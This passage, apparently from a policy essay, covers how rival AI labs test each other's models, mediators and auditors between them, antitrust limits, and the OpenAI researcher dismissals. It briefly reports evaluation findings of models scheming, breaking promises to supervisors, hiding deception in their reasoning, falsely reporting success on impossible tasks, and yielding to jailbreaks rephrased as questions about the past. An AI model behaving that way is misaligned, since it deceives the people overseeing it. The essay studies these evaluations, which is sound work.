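| Conflicting instructions | Follow the operator's rules when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest |
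| Jailbreaks | Resist 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web search | Answer correctly or decline | The Claude models declined up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | Avoid harmful or deceptive actions in 13 simulated tasks, run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, with almost no difference between the two companies |

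In one of the scheming tasks, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and was then put in a situation where using it would produce a much better outcome. In another, the model was given an impossible programming task, and the testers checked whether it falsely reported success. When o3 planned to deceive, it usually wrote this plainly in its reasoning. When Opus 4 did the same, it often didn't mention deception, so OpenAI's researchers found its reasoning harder to interpret.

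The jailbreak scores could easily have started a dispute. An automatic grader marked the answers, but OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, and failed Opus 4, which listed only lawful criteria for choosing tenants. If OpenAI had published the raw scores alone, Anthropic would have had good reason to complain. A future agreement could require testers to check a sample of failures by hand and let the model's owner see them before publication.

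Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits such as flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and self-preservation. It found no model severely misaligned, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating with harmful requests. Each lab published some results that favoured its competitor, which is mildly reassuring about their honesty.

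Neither set of results supports a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI said it knew its own models better, had different access to them, and had barely adapted its tests for Claude. It had built almost all the scheming tasks to defeat its own smaller reasoning models. People had written the conflicting-instruction dialogues while attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged on the others. Both the tasks and the dialogues could miss weaknesses that only Claude has.

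Even the form of the instructions affected scores. In a test where the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away answers, OpenAI left out its "developer message", an extra layer of instructions, because Claude has no equivalent. When OpenAI restored it, o3 scored above 98 percent.

Both companies also warned against reading the results as rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI had designed its tests to be difficult and wanted to learn what models might attempt. Anthropic said its scenarios were simulated, often long, and aimed at high-stakes situations, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic also gave the best argument for testing each other's models, which is that no one team can think of all the ways such scenarios can vary. OpenAI likewise valued Anthropic's choice of unfamiliar subjects, such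 as whistleblowing.

This was a shallow agreement by the standard of Downs and his colleagues. Each company already sold access to the models, and neither promised to delay anything. The tests left out GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, because it wasn't out yet. OpenAI launched it in early August, before either lab published its findings, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. Each company still took a risk by letting its strongest competitor look for weaknesses with some safeguards relaxed and then describe them in public. OpenAI, for example, reported that the Claude models were most vulnerable to forbidden requests rephrased as questions about the past.

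### The quarrel over access to Claude

Anthropic's complaint in August 2025 was about a different use of the same models. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or to reverse-engineer it.

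OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety. The safety questions covered subjects such as self-harm and defamation, and the answers helped OpenAI adjust its own models. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, said testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. She called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

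Anthropic exempted safety testing in a public statement by its spokesman, Nulty, who said OpenAI could keep using the API for benchmarking and safety tests, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that Anthropic had not clarified part of the exemption.

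People involved in the safety tests also treated the cut-off as a separate matter. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Anthropic had revoked the access of a different OpenAI team, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cut-off was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access in future.

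Anthropic punished OpenAI in the area where it believed OpenAI had broken the rules, and publicly left the safety channel open. This is the opposite of linkage that lets one suspected violation end several agreements. The episode is the clearest evidence that a safety channel can survive a commercial dispute, but the evidence is modest because the companies had finished their tests by the end of July and only had to publish them.

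The exemption was also weak because it was defined by purpose. Anthropic said it would allow access for purposes including "benchmarking", which is how OpenAI described what it had been doing. But a company that compares a rival's answers with its own, even in safety tests, learns where its own model is worse and may then improve it. Companies will keep arguing about what such an exemption covers, which is another reason to name the permitted accounts and tests instead.

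### The contract they abandoned

OpenAI and Anthropic later tried to formalize their mutual testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 relayed the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract to test each other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

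These terms were narrow in much the same way as those of the 2025 exercise, but they mainly added legal force and the promise about data. Legal force would have given each company a reason to comply besides the hope of further cooperation, but it could also have turned an unclear case into a lawsuit.

The promise not to keep data addressed the fear of distillation. But deletion is hard for the other side to check, and it destroys evidence. A tester that has kept no answers can't easily defend a finding that the model's owner disputes. The reported terms leave open whether scores and notes would have counted as data. An outside body could store the full answers, so that neither company holds the other's data but both can settle arguments about what a model did.

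The reasons for abandoning the contract are not public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests several, but neither company has confirmed any of them.

One risk is distillation, since anyone who can question a model can collect answers to train a copy. In 2025, the jailbreak test used about 1,200 prompts per model and the scheming test used 1,300 runs. A cap of a few thousand questions would have allowed both tests while limiting how much a copier could collect, though even a few thousand good answers might be useful for training.

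Another is legal liability. If a competitor warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This would make a lab take a warning seriously, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason not to want one written. The contract covered only models already on sale, so a warning would have come too late to affect the decision to release, though it could have made it riskier to keep selling the model unchanged.

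Ehsan also points to rivalry and trade secrets. A lab that reveals where its model fails suffers commercially at once, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety. Trade secrets were probably a less immediate worry than embarrassing results, because the reported terms gave each company little access that it couldn't have bought.

The companies kept cooperating to some extent. By mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That admission soon appeared in a lawsuit.

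### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree on

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They brought the case, Buist v. Anthropic, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They are seeking an injunction, triple damages and a jury trial.

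Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing down and said that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

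The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. In their view, Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent. They add that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

No court had considered these claims when Stan described the complaint on 20 September. The plaintiffs' obvious difficulty is that section 1 covers only agreements, and executives who publicly endorse the same idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything. The work Lehane described might also have been unrelated to speed. But the case shows why a company's lawyers might object even to talking about a slowdown.

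Sincere concern about safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

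A promise to delay the next model limits competition directly, because customers wait longer for a better product. A lab that shares test results promises nothing about its products, and its competitor still decides alone whether to fix, delay or release its own model. American courts generally judge exchanges of information by their likely effects. Sharing results for a model already on sale gives competitors little help in coordinating, but sharing results for an unreleased model, together with its launch date, could let two labs time their releases around each other.

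Sharing can also conceal an agreement to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association over a programme for sharing pollution-control technology. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and had delayed installing it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Labs that share safety research would be at less risk of a similar lawsuit if they published the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and did not discuss release plans with each other.

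Antitrust law and the fear of exposing secrets both push labs towards narrow agreements. A shared test of a released model is the easiest to defend in court, but also the least likely to change what a lab does next. An agreement on the pace of development would change far more, but it carries a much greater legal risk without a waiver or a government order.

### Where rival governments can work together

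Governments don't have to worry about the Sherman Act, but a test could reveal their military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of four areas of technical work, including leaked secrets and planted backdoors. They judged research on verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than joint infrastructure or evaluations.

| Area | Example | Main reason for the judgement |
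|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Each side checks a claim that the other has already made |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The parties mostly write down what they both know |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner could use it for other purposes or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks | Good tests can reveal secrets and show how to make a model stronger |

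Verification is easier when it only has to answer a narrow question. If a government declares which data it used to train a model, an inspector can check the declaration without learning anything else about the data, whereas an inspector who has to discover what the data were learns much more. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, similarly limited aircraft to certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

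Engineers developing a device that checks chips may still need to know a lot about those chips, and an inspector counting chips in a data centre may learn how the building's security works. A partner might also hide a flaw in the device and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols carry even less technical risk, since nobody needs access to the other side's systems. The danger is political, because governments and companies have often used standard-setting to favour their own industries. A protocol may suffer if negotiators care more about advantage than the science.

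Evaluations are harder because a tester tries to draw out the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, which is useful both to someone testing a model and to someone trying to improve it. A reliable measure of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability something to aim at. Bucknall and colleagues still suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, and on research into why test results are unreliable.

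OpenAI and Anthropic chose evaluations, one of the two harder areas. They reduced the risk by testing models already on the market and mainly studying how the models behave, rather than how well they could help build weapons. The American and Chinese governments could also test only models on the market, since companies in both countries sell access to theirs, but they would learn less about the military and unreleased systems that probably worry them most.

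The depth objection applies strongly to protocols. An agreement that only records what two governments already know and do is easy to keep but may gain them little. Bucknall and colleagues compared risks and left the benefits to later research. A shared definition of an incident is more useful than recording existing knowledge and practice, because the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 can't work well until both know when to use it.

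Verification research also requires little at first, but it can make a deeper agreement possible. The joint nuclear measurements of 1988 didn't require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up a weapon or stop testing, but they helped to unblock the Threshold Test Ban Treaty two years later. A small joint project to check how a data centre uses its chips could also prepare for a deeper agreement, provided the governments involved choose a method that a later limit would depend on.

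## Neutral intermediaries between rivals

Even under a narrow testing agreement, two labs can disagree about who should store the models' answers, how to interpret them and when to publish. A neutral intermediary, a third party independent of both labs that gathers, checks or passes on information between them, can take on these tasks if both labs believe what it tells them.

### Four jobs

Labs that have seen different evidence can't easily coordinate a response, as the theory of private monitoring shows. An intermediary can help by turning their separate observations into one finding. Government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tried this on a small scale in late 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), all three gave the same open model the same school mathematics problems, but the scores they measured differed by more than 5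 percentage points. They then shared their code and the model's full answers, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

The American, Singaporean and British institutes scored the model at 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3 on a reading test. The Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. Nobody had made a mistake, and the institutes couldn't fix the gap, so they looked at the range of results instead. An intermediary between rival labs would need their code and logs to tell a bug from a difference of method, and each lab would rather show those to a third party than to its competitor.

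An intermediary needs the most trust when it passes on a verdict but keeps the evidence secret, because the people who receive the verdict can't check it. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint American and British test in 2024. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model and later published a summary, but the British institute withheld its biology results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were reassuring. A short verdict also loses detail, such as the mixed results on hacking tasks, where o1 beat the best comparison model in the American tests, by 45 percent to 35, but lost in the British ones, by 36 percent to 46.

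Inspectors should not judge disputes over their own findings, because an inspector who has reported a breach will be reluctant to admit later that the report was wrong.

An intermediary can also control when each side receives information. It can withhold the number of alarms until a review, which makes occasional cheating easier to deter. It can also give an accused lab time to respond before anyone publishes the accusation. Delay is dangerous if the withheld information is that a model is about to hurt someone, so an agreement needs a maximum delay and an exception for emergencies.

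### One suspected breach, step by step

Suppose labs A and B test each other's models and have promised not to train on the answers. Lab A suspects that B will break the promise and wants to be able to prove any breach without showing B how it found out.

Before the tests begin, A writes 40 odd but harmless phrases and gives them to an intermediary, which picks 20 at random. A plants those 20 in the answers its model gives to B's test accounts and never uses the others. Months later, B releases a new model. The intermediary tests all 40 phrases on it, and the model completes 9 of the planted ones and 1 of the unused ones. If B's model had not been trained on the planted phrases, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 240 times. The random choice also protects B, because A can't frame it by planting only phrases that B's model already tends to produce.

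The result shows that the phrases reached B's model, but not how. B's researchers might have posted transcripts of the tests online, where B's data collection software picked them up. The intermediary has to look at B's records to find out.

| Step | What the intermediary learns | What lab A learns | What lab B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complains | The grounds for A's suspicion | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
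| The intermediary tests B's model through ordinary customer accounts | Which phrases the model completes | That a test is under way | Nothing yet |
| The intermediary asks for B's training records | Where the phrases came from | Nothing new | That there is a complaint about training on test answers |
| B replies | B's explanation | Nothing new | How strong the evidence is, but not the phrases |
| The intermediary passes its file to a separate panel, which rules | The ruling | Whether B broke the agreement, and the remedy | The same |
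| The panel publishes after a fixed delay | Nothing new | What the public learns | What the public learns |

Lab A never sees B's training data, and because B never sees the phrases, A can use the method again. The panel can also choose a remedy that fits the explanation. If the transcripts got in by accident, B might only have to remove them and check its filters.

The procedure puts Lab B at a disadvantage because it has to defend itself against evidence it can't examine. British courts face the same problem in some national security cases, where a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused without revealing it. Lab B could likewise name an outside expert to check the phrases and the statistics.

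### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn its leader that Britain would fight. Haig was right, but the Argentines didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where a Russian source said the Serbs were told to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave way. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to whose side the mediator was on. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not the British were bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to urge a concession unless the threat was real. (Kydd notes that some scholars doubt the threat of invasion mattered much in 1999.)

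The same problem affects even a mediator who favours neither side and only wants peace. Two labs can stand in for the states in Kydd's model. They share something worth 1 point, such as time on a joint testing cluster. Lab A has 0.6 of it and lab B has 0.4. B threatens to quit unless it gets more. If B quits, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.6 minus whatever it loses from the breakdown. Only B knows that loss, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Half the time the loss is above 0.2, and B is bluffing because it would rather keep its 0.4 than quit.

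A mediator has a clue about whether lab B is bluffing, and the clue is right 60 percent of the time. Lab A's best offer to B is 0.50 if it believes a report that B is probably bluffing, and 0.58 if it believes that B is probably serious. When the clue points to a bluff, an honest report leads to a breakdown 20 percent of the time, but a false report that B is serious leads to one only 3 percent of the time. A mediator who cares only about preventing a breakdown will therefore say that B is serious whatever the clue indicates. Lab A can work this out, so it ignores the mediator.

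Lab A will believe a mediator who also wants A to keep a large share. With these numbers, and a mediator who loses as much as A does from the conflict itself, the mediator will be honest only if it values A's share between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as A does. A mediator who values it less will exaggerate B's resolve, and one who values it more will understate it.

The result assumes that the mediator has its own information, uses it only to say how determined one side is, and deals with the parties once. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because they risk more by lying, as a free press is more likely to expose them. Their data from 1816 to 2001 support both this idea and Kydd's argument about bias.

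Between labs, however, the question is usually whether the other side will keep its promises, and here a mediator's bias does harm. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) models two parties who would both like to cooperate if they were sure of not being exploited, and a mediator who knows something about how each behaved before. In a single encounter, the parties can trust the mediator only if it would rather see no deal than see either of them exploited.

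Suppose the mediator gains 1 point if both labs cooperate, gains nothing if neither does, and loses x points if one exploits the other. From its evidence, it estimates a 20 percent chance that B will keep the agreement. If it vouches for B anyway and A believes it, its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.8x. If it warns A, there is no deal and its payoff is 0, so it will give the warning only if x is more than 0.25. An evaluator that wins praise or funding when labs sign agreements, and suffers little when one of them cheats, will vouch too readily.

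A mediator that works with the same parties repeatedly finds it easier to be honest, because it has a reputation to lose. In Kydd's (2006) model, the wish to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias. This favours a permanent body that works with many labs over an envoy appointed to rescue one agreement. It is also a reason to have different people check compliance and broker concessions, since a broker under pressure to save a deal has a motive to soften the facts.

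### When a mediator needs no power to enforce

An arbitrator can impose a settlement, whereas a mediator can only suggest one. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that in its model a mediator can prevent conflict as often as an arbitrator can, provided the mediator hears each side in private and chooses carefully what to reveal.

In a simple example, two labs divide the benefits of an agreement, worth a total of 1 point. If the agreement breaks down, the race that follows leaves only 0.8 to share. Each lab is equally likely to be strong or weak in a race, and only the lab itself knows which. When a strong lab races a weak one, the strong lab gets 0.64 and the weak lab gets 0.16. Two equally strong or equally weak labs get 0.4 each. A strong lab that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 0.52 from a race and will refuse an equal split, which would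 give it 0.5.

The labs could say how strong they are, but a weak lab would claim to be strong to get a larger share. To discourage this, the talks must sometimes fail when both labs say they are strong. The table gives the best arrangement of each kind for these numbers.

| What the labs report | Arbitrator | Mediator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
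| One strong, one weak | Strong lab gets 0.60 | Strong lab gets 0.64 in 69% of cases, otherwise an equal split | Strong lab gets 0.64 |
| Both strong | Breakdown in 57% of cases, otherwise an equal split | Breakdown in 57% of cases, otherwise an equal split | Breakdown in 82% of cases, otherwise an equal split |
| Overall chance of breakdown | 14% | 14% | 21% |

An arbitrator can make the strong lab accept 0.60. A mediator can't, because a strong lab that knows its rival is weak would rather race and get 0.64. So the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split without saying why. The strong lab then thinks its rival has a 42 percent chance of being weak and a 58 percent chance of being strong. At those odds, racing is worth 0.5, the same as the equal split, so the strong lab has no reason to refuse. Averaged over both of the mediator's proposals, it gets 0.60, the same as under arbitration.

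This method wouldn't work in direct talks, because the labs would learn each other's strength at once. The mediator's advantage comes from confidentiality, which fits shuttle diplomacy, where a mediator meets each side separately.

Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator is unbiased, has no information of its own, and wants to minimise the chance of conflict as judged before it hears the reports. It must also be able to commit to walking away. When two strong labs report honestly, the mediator knows that an equal split would suit both, yet it has to let the talks fail more than half the time. Without that commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The labs' private information must also be about how well each would do in a race. Other researchers assumed it was about each side's cost of conflict and found no advantage in shuttle diplomacy.

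Kydd objected in 2003 to models of this kind because a real mediator who could prevent a conflict wouldn't deliberately let it happen. He wrote that the mediator in these models is an automaton without beliefs or preferences. Hörner and colleagues reply that real mediators and disputants do see the value of a commitment to quit. Labs could also use a program that takes their sealed reports and draws the outcome at random. But the labs could still talk to each other after the program announced a breakdown, and if they expected to do so, a weak lab would have less reason to report honestly.

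Neither model covers an intermediary that one of the rivals secretly uses for its own ends. The best-known case of this comes from Iraq.

### How UNSCOM lost its neutrality

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied.

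UNSCOM answered to the Security Council but depended on governments for almost everything. Governments lent it inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane with its pilots, and several intelligence services suggested where to look. When Iraq began moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections, UNSCOM started listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how the concealment worked. It had no codebreakers, so it needed governments' help with this too.

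The same radio traffic showed how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, and the United States wanted to overthrow him. In 1998 the Americans took over the listening with their own equipment, and the inspector Scott Ritter complained that UNSCOM no longer got the full results. Newspapers reported in early 1999 that American technicians had also hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to spy on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

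By then the inspections were over. Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies, ended its cooperation in stages between August and October 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors for the last time on 16 December, hours before American and British forces began four days of bombing. The targets included the security organisations around Saddam.

Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the beginning, when it still had weapons to hide, so the spying can't explain all its behaviour. But the spying gave Iraq a true accusation to make and weakened other governments' support for the commission. It also made honest inspectors look like spies, even though the commission's leaders apparently didn't know about the hidden devices.

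UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, tried to correct this. The UN employed UNMOVIC's staff directly and paid for the work from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted information from intelligence services but refused to give them any in return. The same rule would suit an AI evaluator, because it would let the evaluator accept help from a government or lab without becoming an informant for it. The rule is hard to enforce when the helper also installs the equipment. An evaluator that runs its tests on computers borrowed from a lab may unknowingly reveal the questions to that lab.

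### The candidates for AI

Rival labs and governments could already turn to several organisations as intermediaries. An intermediary's usefulness depends on what it can see, who pays it, whether it can publish bad news, and whether both sides accept it.

Government institutes have the best combination of access and secure funding. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models from competing companies at public expense and can consult people with classified knowledge. The National Security Agency helped the American institute test o1's hacking abilities, and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. That expertise makes the results more useful to Washington, but after UNSCOM, Chinese officials would be unlikely to regard an institute that works with the National Security Agency as neutral. Singapore might do better,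 since it has close ties with both the United States and China and its institute took part in the 2024 tests.

METR is a non-profit organisation in California that measures what AI agents can do on their own. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free access to their models. The companies must consent to this access and can attach conditions. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it received confidential information about the model, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this, which helps readers judge the report, but they can't tell from the disclosure what the report would have contained otherwise. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the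 field's science and independence.

The Frontier Model Forum already passes information between rivals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempted break-ins, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum is suited to passing on warnings, because everyone gains from hearing them early. It is less suited to judging disputes, because the members who fund and govern it would also be the accused. Neither Musk's company, then called xAI, nor any Chinese lab was a member when the others signed.

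Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a body to set standards for the industry. The talks began before Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Rubio-Licht (2026) adds in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the body would test advanced models before release, and that the idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

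FINRA's members pay for it, as the labs presumably would for theirs. But American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. An AI body without legal backing would have none of these powers, so a lab could ignore an unwelcome result or leave. If the body's leading members agreed to hold back any model that failed, they might also face antitrust claims like those in the lawsuit over the September calls.

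| Candidate | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Standing with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Voluntary agreements, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | The government, often after consulting the company | Good among allied countries and their companies, poor between the United States and China |
| METR | By each company's consent | Mostly donors | METR, unless it accepts conditions in return for access | Works with competing labs, but has no formal authority over them |
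| Frontier Model Forum | What members choose to share | Members | Members | Good among members, weak with outsiders |
| Proposed standards body | Tests before release | Not settled | Not settled | Smaller labs may fear that the leaders will write the rules |

The four jobs should be split among several bodies. An evaluator such as METR could produce the shared finding, and the Forum could carry urgent warnings. Disputes would need a separate panel whose members neither lab can dismiss, and no such panel exists. A government institute could handle the few questions that require secret knowledge.

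Even excellent evaluators can only report what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as measurement standards and a duty for companies to fix any problems identified. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would supply some of these tools by requiring leading labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports the bill, but the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

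### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

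The two-page accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor should check it again. All of them should report to an independent committee of the board, which has to make sure someone fixes the problems they find.

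The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

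A company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will check. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company also sets its own standards, so two labs could both pass and still differ greatly in how carefully they work. The December commitments don't include publishing the auditor's report or showing it to the other signatories. Unless a company does so anyway, its rivals will learn only that it has an auditor.

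The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors themselves, an arrangement that has failed in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both firms collapsed within two years. Andersen's need to protect its reputation did not prevent this, probably because people could discover a bad audit only much later. Companies that want their rivals to believe an AI auditor could have another body appoint it for a term fixed in advance, and could ban it from selling them anything else.

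The accord could still be a step towards a shared intermediary. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt one audit method and agree on which results to exchange. Musk's proposal in September for labs to test one another's models before release included three or four Chinese companies. If the exchange of audit results is ever to include foreign labs, the task force may be a less suitable place for it, because its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Nothing suggests that Clayton would see the audits, but a Chinese company would probably want more than an assurance of that before joining.

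### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with embedded staff gets much of its information by talking to a company's employees, and the company may object to what those employees say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

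The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. In a letter, the three also said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

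The public record doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that company rules protect. OpenAI investigated the matter and decided the penalty itself, so outsiders have only the two sides' accounts to judge whether the rules were clear and the punishment was fair.

Whatever the researchers did, the case is likely to make other employees more careful. Someone who doesn't know which conversations are allowed risks their career by answering a question, while staying silent is usually safe. The evaluator then hears less and may not notice, because an employee avoiding a subject looks much like one with nothing to report.

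Clear rules on contact with an evaluator would reduce this problem. They should first list what employees may discuss without permission, such as test results, known safeguard failures and doubts about the company's published safety claims. For subjects that need more protection, such as training methods and model weights, the rules could name who gives approval and set a deadline of perhaps three working days. If the company refuses or doesn't answer, the evaluator should be free to say so publicly, without revealing anything confidential.

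Employees also need to know which channels to use. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how people communicated, and a company has good reason to keep its secrets off personal phones and private accounts. A shared, secure system would meet that objection and leave a record. But if managers can read the record, employees won't use the system to criticise them. The evaluator could hold the record instead and open it only in a dispute.

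Some people will still disclose too much by accident. When they do, the evaluator should have to seal the information, tell the company that it fell outside the agreed scope, and leave it out of the report unless it reveals a serious danger. This matters even more if the evaluator also works for a competitor. The evaluator would then need a separate team for each company, and its staff would have to wait before taking a job at either.

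The hardest rule for a company to accept is that an outsider should decide whether an employee broke the other rules. An outside panel could hear these cases before a dismissal becomes final, with the right to read both the messages and the company's policy. In the meantime, the company could suspend the employee's access to secrets. It would lose some control over its staff, but it would gain a way to show that it had punished the employee for leaking secrets rather than for giving a warning.

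## Graduated responses to suspected breaches

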